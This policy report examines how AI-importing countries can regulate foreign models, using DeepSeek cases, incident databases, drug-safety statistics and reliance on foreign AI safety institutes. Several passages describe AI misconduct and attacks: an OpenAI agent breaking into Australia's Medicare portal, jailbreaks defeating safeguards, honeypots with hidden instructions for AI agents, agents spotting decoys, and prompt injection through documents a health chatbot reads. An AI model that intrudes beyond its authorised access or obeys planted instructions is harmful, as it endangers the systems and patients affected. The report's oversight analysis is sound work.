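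DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because it thought the service did not warn users clearly enough that its answers may be made up. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings. Anyone who opens the chatbot can check whether the warnings are there.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further with its privacy case. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025 and analysed the company's app, finding that the app communicated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the commission's advice to suspend new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it.

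In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance cloud business, until 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have those prompts deleted and to publish its privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a revised policy, and the commission said it would check that DeepSeek complied.

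Of these cases, Korea's comes closest to verification by a regulator. The commission could read the new policy and watch where the app sent its traffic, but it could not see whether DeepSeek's servers passed the prompts on to someone else or whether a company in Beijing had deleted the old ones.

Suspending the app also left the model available. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and other companies were already offering it from their own servers. This was not a problem for the Korean commission, because a Korean company running R1 on its own machines sends no data to China. But suspending the app would not have helped a regulator worried about the jailbreaks that CAISI later found very effective against DeepSeek's models, because every copy would have had the same weakness.

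### What withdrawal can achieve

The threat of losing a market works best on a company that wants to stay in it. DeepSeek was willing to argue with the Garante and leave the Italian app stores, but in South Korea it negotiated its return in a little over ten weeks. Similarly, in 2023 OpenAI cut off Italian users of ChatGPT after an order from the Garante, then restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

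The country also has to be able to manage without the model. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked one of many chatbots and left X itself running. Blocking a model that hospitals and tax offices depend on would hurt them immediately, as customers in allied countries found when Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026. A ministry that wants to keep this option needs a second supplier and a tested way of switching to it. It could also start with a narrower measure, such as a ban on new downloads or on official use.

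Australia had tried the last of these in February 2025, when it banned DeepSeek from government devices. A ban on ChatGPT would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because the agent was not ChatGPT and no Australian was using it. The threat of losing business can still influence how the developer behaves afterwards. OpenAI sells subscriptions in Australia and is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. It sent Kwon from the United States to apologise and said it would welcome mandatory reporting before any Australian law required it to.

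Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that AI companies are too rich for fines alone to deter them, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The timeline suggests a narrower reason for caution about any penalty, whether a fine, prosecution or exclusion from the market. The Australian government did not know for 83 days that there was anything to punish. A developer risks little by staying silent if outsiders are unlikely to find the breach, and a heavy penalty for the breach itself could make silence more attractive. The bill would therefore need to punish concealment more severely than the incident, and to protect companies that report early, as recommendation 4 proposes.

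## What incident reports and incident databases can show

The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from the company that caused it. Usually nobody notifies the government, so a regulator that wants to know what harm AI models have done has to start with news reports. Two public databases collect these reports.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in each case. They work mostly from press reports and describe the result as a record of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual figure was below 100 until 2022.

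The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automated monitor, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then pick out incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In September 2026, the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards combined.

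Nobody at the OECD verifies the articles, and the monitor sometimes sorts them oddly. It lists both an Australian bank chief's warning about job cuts and a prediction that AI will crash the price of Bitcoin as hazards. One entry combines OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

### Why the count goes up

The AI Incident Database recorded 55 per cent more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a rise can occur because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because people report more of the harm. If use grew by more than 55 per cent that year and reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use fell.

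The OECD has tried to adjust for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. In January 2026 it described this share as stable, although incidents were rising, and by September it described the share as falling. The calculation adjusts for how much journalists write about AI but not for how much people use it. More news about AI investment would also lower the share, even if chatbots were no safer.

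Press attention can also raise or lower the number of reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest brings in more reports, while ordinary failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), news coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 as accidents became rarer.

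Incident counts also depend on editors' choices. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton had seen reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

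A single database entry can cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimated that there were between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations in 2025, and the composites presumably account for nearly all of them.

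### What the databases miss in importing countries

Atherton searched Kosovo's local press for incidents, but few other countries have had a similar search. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor covers more languages, but it can only find incidents that news outlets have reported.

The resulting bias could be large. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 study which found that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. A regulator in Lusaka has no reason to assume that the gap is smaller for AI incidents, though it may be.

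Well-known companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has many users, so its high count may partly reflect real harm. But a local firm's chatbot built on a downloaded Chinese model could do similar harm without making the news.

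Incident reports can easily miss slow harms, wherever they are collected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report.

A country's absence from both databases is therefore weak evidence that AI has caused little harm there. The country's regulator could do what Atherton did and have someone who reads the local languages search several years of news. The search would show what kinds of harm occur, though not how often.

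### Signals and denominators

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Under spontaneous reporting, doctors and patients send in reports of reactions they suspect a drug has caused. Regulators look for a signal, which is a higher rate of reports than expected. A signal justifies an investigation but does not prove that the drug caused the reactions.

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of people who took the drug. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) uses reports per 10,000 daily doses. When regulators lack such a figure, they can use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all the others.

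The table applies the method to chatbots, using invented figures for 2,000 complaints to a consumer agency.

| | Dangerous medical advice | All other complaints | Total complaints | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 270 | 300 | 3 million |
| All other models | 60 | 1,640 | 1,700 | 6 million |

Medical advice accounts for 30 of Model A's 300 complaints, or 10 per cent, and for 60 of the other models' 1,700, or 3.5 per cent. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 2.8. Under a rule that British drug-safety researchers published in 2001, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal if there are at least three reports and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the figures depart from chance. It is about 25 here, so Model A's medical-advice complaints count as a signal.

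The last column, which the agency would not normally have, shows that Model A drew ten complaints about medical advice per million users, the same rate as the other models. Its ratio is high only because its users complained less about everything else, perhaps because the product is free and so draws no billing complaints. The method can also miss a bad product, because a model that drew twice as many complaints of every kind as its rivals would have a ratio of 1.

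Publicity can also raise the ratio, because a lawsuit in the news prompts people to report similar cases. An agency without user numbers can still use the ratio to decide which complaints to read first.

### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that measured how many drug reactions never reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent, or about sixteen unreported reactions for every one reported.

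The share of cases that get reported varies widely, so a regulator cannot estimate the true number by multiplying its reports by a fixed factor such as 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72 per cent of severe skin reactions to drugs. A hundred reports could therefore represent 2,500 cases at the Canadian rate or about 140 at the Australian one.

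Reporting also changes over time. In Ghana, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Better reporting is a much more likely explanation than medicines becoming ten times as dangerous. Similarly, if AI complaints rise after a country opens a new channel for them, the increase may reflect better reporting rather than more harm.

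Some people don't report an adverse drug reaction because they never suspect the drug. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 health professionals had never reported a reaction, and 43 of them said they would have if they had noticed one. Harm from AI may be even harder to recognise. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot may blame the clinic or the illness.

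### What compulsory reporting changes

A legal duty to report may achieve little if nobody can tell who has broken it. Swedish doctors were required to report serious drug reactions, but a 2004 study of hospital records by Bäckström and colleagues found that about 86 per cent had gone unreported. By contrast, the mainly voluntary American system for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife receives an estimated 91 per cent of those involving commercial aircraft, according to research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Bird strikes are often hard to overlook, however, and at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one.

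Compulsory reporting works better when a product records its own failures. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report crashes that happened while driver-assistance software was running or within 30 seconds of its use. They reported 392 in less than eleven months, while the AI Incident Database was recording only about a hundred incidents a year across all types of AI. Tesla reported 273 of the crashes. NHTSA warned that this did not show Teslas were more dangerous, because it had no figures for the distance driven. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers relied on customers to report crashes.

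A company that serves a closed model can keep a record of conversations because they pass through its servers. A company that publishes a model's weights for others to download may never learn of a failure. A reporting duty that applied equally to both would probably produce more reports about the closed model, even if the open one did more harm.

McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies also have a reason not to keep detailed records of harm, which can become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data, but after eight years this has not happened as planned. Wei and Heim suggest that, because penalties discourage reporting, a government that wants both to learn from failures and to punish them may need a separate system for each.

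McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents because they already have ways to share information about them. For an importing country, this would cover an agent that breaks into a government portal but not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The second kind of harm is likely to affect more people, so a health ministry should not wait for the security agency to finish before starting its own work.

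### Which model failed, and how many people use it

A pharmacist who reports a drug reaction can read the product name and batch number off the box. Someone harmed by an AI product may know only the name of the app, and the company behind the app may not know which version of the model answered. If reports give only a name such as "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has used for successive releases, a regulator cannot tell whether they describe one persistent fault or several short-lived ones.

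Often nobody knows which model was involved in an incident. The AI Incident Database files such cases under "unknown generative AI tools". According to MIT's classification of the database, about half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video, such as one of a president selling investments, rarely shows which model made it.

Hundreds of products can use the same model, so the same fault may reach a bank, a school and a clinic, each of which reports it to a different supervisor. Mengesha and colleagues note that not even the EU requires any authority to combine or publish the reports. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can share incidents confidentially. But the site collects reports of attacks on AI systems and other malicious acts, not of harmful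 answers to ordinary users.

Developers and hosting companies hold the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates from incident reports, but a government can estimate some of these figures itself. Stein and Dunlop observe that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. Similar data could show roughly how many residents subscribe to each chatbot. Where a developer collects a consumption tax, as OpenAI does in Australia, the tax office may have another estimate. Neither source would cover free users, so a question in a regular household survey would probably be more useful.

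### What a country can collect without the developer

Consumer agencies, medical councils and data-protection authorities already receive complaints, and could ask complainants which AI product they used and when, and invite them to attach the conversation. Hospitals and poison centres could ask a similar question. Wei and Heim describe how American monitoring of pesticides draws on farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because no single group sees all the harm. Such reports do not pass through the developer, but a doctor can seldom establish that a patient would have been fine without the chatbot.

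Courts have an advantage in identifying the product involved in an incident because they can order people to answer questions. Nineteen of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer roundup concern errors in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and similar records. In one, an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents an AI had invented. In another, a South African government white paper contained fictitious references. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and a judge can require the lawyer to name the tool. Police investigations can also identify a product, as in Finland, where an attacker who stabbed three pupils had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. But court and police records over-represent harms that lead to lawsuits or arrests, and they can take years to appear.

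Server logs record which addresses contacted a system, when, and what they requested. A government needs these logs to check a developer's account of a break-in, and it has to keep them long enough. The Medicare break-in took almost three months to become known, so an agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had only OpenAI's account of it.

A government could also run honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users, so anyone who enters one is suspect. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses and hid instructions to language models in the text an intruder would see. Ordinary attack software ignores such instructions. A person might follow them, but more slowly than the AI agents in their trials, which typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

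In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. At least one of these was probably made by a person, since its commands were often more than ten seconds apart. The results date from January 2025, when far fewer people used agents, so they are weak evidence of the number today.

The method also misses agents that ignore hidden instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's public hijacking attacks, so an agent built on that model might pass through such a decoy unnoticed. Agents can recognise decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind an attack, cites an agent that identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed the clues and 19 per cent of the time when it did not.

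Some newer decoys identify attackers by running code on the attackers' machines. A government that did this to an OpenAI agent might itself be breaking into a foreign company's computers. A simpler decoy is a fake file, placed among real ones, that sends an alert when anyone opens it. The alert would not show whether the intruder was an AI, but it might have exposed the agent that read files in the Medicare portal.

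Local deployers are probably the best source, because a regulator can give them orders. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends that India, which has no general AI law, extend its existing telecoms rules to cover AI incidents. Such rules could require every deployer to record the model and version behind each answer, count its conversations and report serious failures.

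A count of conversations would let the regulator turn incident reports into failure rates. Suppose one hospital's chatbot gave 12 dangerous answers in 400,000 conversations, and a second hospital's chatbot, built on a different model, gave 12 in 100,000. The second rate is four times the first, a difference too large to explain by chance. If the two hospitals had similar patients and looked equally hard for failures, the regulator would have good reason to question the second supplier, without needing any figures from the developer.

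A small country would still miss rare harms. Suppose a model seriously injures one user in a million each year and people report 6 per cent of cases, as with drugs. A country with ten million users would have about ten injuries a year and a 55 per cent chance of receiving no reports. Ten such countries together would expect six reports a year, enough to meet the three-report minimum for a signal. They would detect it only if they pooled their reports and recorded the model and version in the same way.

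## Relying on the results of foreign AI safety institutes

Small countries can learn from pooled incident reports about harm that has already happened. They depend for evidence from before a model goes on sale on the few governments that developers allow to test their models. Officials call it reliance when a regulator uses another authority's findings but makes its own decision. Reliance needs no agreement between governments, so Kenya's health ministry can read a British test report today and decide how much weight to give it.

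### What another country's institute can offer

UK AISI is the obvious source of test results on closed American models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading companies have let the institute test models before release, and Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its testers can work with safeguards switched off, which no retail customer can do. Developers can still correct the faults that testers find before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. An importing country benefits from each correction even if nobody there reads the institute's report.

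Years of access also let an institute measure trends. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the five-month doubling rate, a year-old estimate of task length would be too low by a factor of about five, so a regulator should not rely on old reassurances about models' hacking ability.

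The institute also publishes Inspect, an open-source testing framework. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A regulator in Lima could take a British test, replace the questions with Spanish or Quechua ones and keep the rest.

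### What a published evaluation contains

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released that October. The model is long out of date, but the document is a good example of a joint evaluation. The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the results with those of the previous version and two OpenAI models, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

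The safeguard results were the most useful to a foreign regulator. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British testers also used jailbreaks of their own and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes said this finding applied only to the version of the safeguards they had tested, and called their results preliminary because they had little time.

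Readers could not fully repeat the British tests because the institute kept its own jailbreaks private. This was reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak helps people misuse the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous test material and details of jailbreaks.

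Other omissions are harder for an importing country to work around. In May 2024, UK AISI published results for five models identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. A ministry could conclude that it should not trust any leading model's refusals, but it could not use the results to choose between products. The institute's later report on trends found that the safeguards of every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* adds that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but a buyer would need to know which models took hours.

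Published scores can also seem more decisive than they are. In their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the institutes reported that o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). A gap of four challenges could easily be due to chance.

### Three rounds of joint testing

An importing country would have more confidence in a foreign result if another team had obtained the same one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has tried to find out how closely such results agree. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.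 It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

The network has run three joint exercises, summarised below.

| Round | Models | Languages | Tasks | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge; accuracy when answering from a supplied text; multilingual ability | Small differences in method changed the results |
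| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Ten, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi | More than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Strength of safeguards, by language and type of harm; agreement between human and automated graders |
| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | English and several others | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | The exercise concentrated on problems of method, not on comparing scores |

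The first round is a reason not to read much into small differences between two institutes' scores. If teams can get different results from the same model because they set it up differently, a gap of a few points between a British score and a Japanese one may have nothing to do with the model.

The second round was closest to an importing country's concerns. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Kenya took part. Different teams handled different languages, so some of the variation in results may come from the translators and graders. Two teams would have to grade the same answers in the same language to separate this from differences in how the models performed.

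The July 2025 round is the latest the network has published. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the same three leaders. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025). Neither Australian account names the United States among the participants in the second and third rounds.

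In July 2026, the network issued its first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to grade answers the same way whenever they compare models, but to consider adapting the prompts if they want to see each model at its best. It also advises them to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of propensity or the interpretation of results, which are the areas where an importing regulator most needs help. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

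### How Britain lost its early access and regained it

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access, and announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. Two days later, Politico reported that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies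 shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and said that neither the White House nor the companies had immediately responded to a request for comment.

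Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the interval between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's study of the July testing incident includes results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the institute eventually tested them. But Opus 5.5 was already on sale when the request became public. An institute that first sees a model after its launch can warn buyers, but it can no longer get a fault corrected before anyone is exposed to it.

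The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from four developers and the institute on 13 October, two days after the reported reversal. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

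The committee wants a legal power to obtain models, which would help if the only obstacle were a company's own reluctance. It would help less in a repeat of September, when the company's own government was behind the refusal. The company would have to disobey one government or the other, and Washington has more power over it than London. The EU could face the same difficulty if it used its right to demand access.

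A regulator that relies on British reports should check when the institute tested a model and whether it had early access. If no report appears, the institute may have found nothing worth publishing, or it may never have received the model.

### What has to match

Even a good report describes one model under one set of conditions. Before a regulator applies a result at home, six things should match.

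| Condition | Why it matters | What the regulator can do if it does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developers release successive models under one name | Repeat a sample of the test on the version in use |
| Safeguards | Institutes often switch filters off to measure ability | Treat the result as what the model could do if the filters failed |
| Language | Both refusals and accuracy vary between languages | Put translated questions to the local product |
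| Tools and instructions | Web search, access to records and a local system prompt all change behaviour | Test the complete product |
| Date | People find new jailbreaks and better ways to draw out abilities | Trust old findings of weakness more than old reassurance, and retest both |
| Type of harm | A test of knowledge about pathogens does not measure wrong doses | Look for another report or run a new test |

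When a foreign institute finds a weakness in a model, that result is generally more likely to apply to the local product than a result that found none. If the institute has broken a model's safeguards, a regulator whose citizens use the same version should assume that others can too, until a test of the local product suggests otherwise. That test may take an afternoon if the institute shares the jailbreak in confidence. A result that found no weakness might not apply locally because of any one of the six conditions, and the regulator may not know which.

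The table also shows why a report on a model is only a starting point for judging a product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for realistic tests of the complete system. The local deployer chooses most of the parts around the model, and a foreign institute will probably never see them.

### A foreign report and a local health chatbot

Suppose a Kenyan health ministry offers a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Swahili. It runs on a closed American model, looks up the national treatment guidelines and can book appointments. It handles 50,000 conversations a month. A foreign institute has published a report on the same model, with three findings, all invented for this example:

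- With filters off, the model gave expert-level help in planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.
- With filters on, testers needed six hours to find a general jailbreak.
- With filters on, the model gave six dangerous answers to 3,000 English health questions, or 0.2 per cent.

The ministry first asks its supplier which version the chatbot uses. The institute tested a version from March, but the chatbot runs one from June. The ministry cannot get the March version, so it treats all three findings as provisional.

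The pathogen result matters to the country's security agencies but is little help in deciding whether to keep the clinic's chatbot. Anyone planning an attack with a pathogen could use the same model through an ordinary account, so closing the chatbot would barely reduce the danger. The result also does not show whether the chatbot gives parents the right dose of a fever medicine.

The jailbreak result is more relevant, although few patients would spend six hours attacking a health service. The material that the chatbot adds to the model may be easier to attack. For example, instructions hidden in the guidelines it reads might change its advice to every patient who asks about malaria. The institute tested the model without those documents, so the ministry has to test for this itself.

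The rate of dangerous answers, which looks the most useful of the three, is the least safe to carry over because the version, language and tools all differ from those in the report. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the chatbot would give about 100 dangerous answers a month, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The ministry can check this with 300 real questions in Swahili, graded by clinicians who speak the language. If the foreign rate applied, the chance of three or more dangerous answers would be only about 2 per cent. If the true rate were ten times higher, at 2 per cent, that chance would be about 94 per cent. The test is therefore good at detecting a large increase in the rate, but it cannot confirm the foreign figure. Even if no answers were dangerous, the upper bound on the rate would be 1 per cent by the rule of three, or 500 dangerous answers a month.

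France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by identifying the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. The ministry might decide in advance that if the chatbot gave three or more dangerous answers, it would have to stop advising on medicines until the ministry had run a larger test. If it gave fewer, the service could continue while nurses reviewed a sample of conversations every week. The foreign report would have helped the ministry choose what to test, but the ministry would base its decision mostly on the 300 local answers.

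### One strong institute or several

Relying on one institute takes little staff time, since a small regulator can assign one person to follow UK AISI's publications, learn its methods and build a relationship with its staff. Following five institutes takes more time, and their results may conflict because of differences in method that only a specialist could explain. NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

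The argument for relying on several institutes is that one may notice what another missed. Suppose each institute has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes were independent, three institutes would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each institute's misses came from something they share, such as the same public test questions, all three would miss it about 10 per cent of the time. A second institute would reduce the figure from 20 per cent to about 11, and a third would reduce it only to about 10.

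Blind spots of this kind have already occurred. The choices that made the July 2026 incident possible were common practice among testers. Narayan said that established security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that incident and the others disclosed over the summer. If every institute adopts Inspect and the network's guidance, their results will be easier to compare, but the institutes may also make more of the same mistakes. An importing country that already relies on one institute would therefore gain more by adding one with different methods than one with the same methods.

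Secrecy is another reason to want results from more than one evaluator. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data to see how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It published its report with passages removed, and the Commons committee asked to see them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

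A regulator in Accra is unlikely to get such material if even a parliament in a country where the company has offices has to argue for it. A second institute with access to the same evidence could check the first one's conclusions without publishing any secrets. The regulator would still not see the evidence, but it would know that two teams had read it and agreed.

National interest also affects the choice. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press found in November that officials at the centre, since renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is therefore a weaker sole source on American models, because its government wants those models to sell, although none of this shows that anyone altered a result.

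Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute can be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Their argument is reasonable, but they also want the institute to help British testing firms win business, and the Commons committee hopes Britain will lead the world in exporting such services. Helping those firms would give the institute some reason to present British tests as the standard and to avoid offending the companies that give it access.

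For closed American models, an importing country has few independent institutes to choose from, because few have early access. The ones with access depend on the same companies and, as became clear in September, on the same government. UK AISI is the best main source for these models, provided the regulator runs a local test before acting on its results. A second opinion is much easier to get for open-weight models, which institutes can test without permission. Singapore or Japan would be a sensible source, since both have led joint tests across languages.

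## Mutual recognition and what other industries show

Under reliance, a health ministry is free to ignore a British test report. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the ministry and Britain would each promise in advance to accept certain results from the other. This would save both sides work, but if one side got a result wrong, the other would accept the error too.

Without a mutual recognition agreement, a country can still judge another country's system equivalent to its own, meaning that the other system works differently but checks the same things well enough. This judgement can be one-sided, so Malawi could find Japan's testing equivalent without Japan ever assessing Malawi's. A mutual recognition agreement, by contrast, obliges each country to accept the other's results.

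Agreements also differ in what a country has to accept. The EU and the United States accept each other's factual findings about medicine factories, but each decides for itself how to respond. EU countries accept each other's approvals of cars, so a car model approved in one can be sold in all of them.

### What a recognised result rests on

Suppose a testing firm in Singapore certifies that a chatbot is safe enough for clinics, and Peru accepts the certificate. The certificate means little unless both countries have agreed on a standard with a pass mark, such as at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 on a specified kind of test.

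Peru also needs to know that the firm is competent and independent. Accreditation provides that assurance. A national body examines the firm's staff, methods and finances, usually against an international standard such as ISO/IEC 17025, which covers laboratories. It does not evaluate the products the firm tests.

An accreditation body can be careless too, so these bodies review one another. Peer review takes far less work than having every country inspect every other. Ten countries would need 90 assessments to inspect one another separately, but only ten if a joint team audited each country once and shared its report. Laboratory accreditation bodies have had an international arrangement of this kind since 2000.

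Finally, each country needs a clause that lets it suspend recognition when something goes wrong. Without one, Peru would have to either keep accepting certificates from a firm it no longer trusted or break the agreement.

### Twenty-one years to recognise medicine inspectors

Regulators inspect medicine factories for good manufacturing practice, which includes sound equipment, accurate records and reliable quality checks. In 1998 the United States and the European Community agreed to rely on each other's inspections. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) that nearly three months into the transition period, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no comprehensive plan for assessing the European inspectorates and could not update its cost estimate. The two sides never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's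 *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

The FDA and European regulators tried again in 2014, this time building on the audits that European inspectorates were already doing of one another. The FDA observed these audits. At the first one it attended, auditors from Britain and Norway examined Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists. According to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, by FDA official Abdoo (2019), the agency also had to check that each country had adequate rules on conflicts of interest, and agree confidentiality terms with each regulator so that they could exchange unpublished inspection reports.

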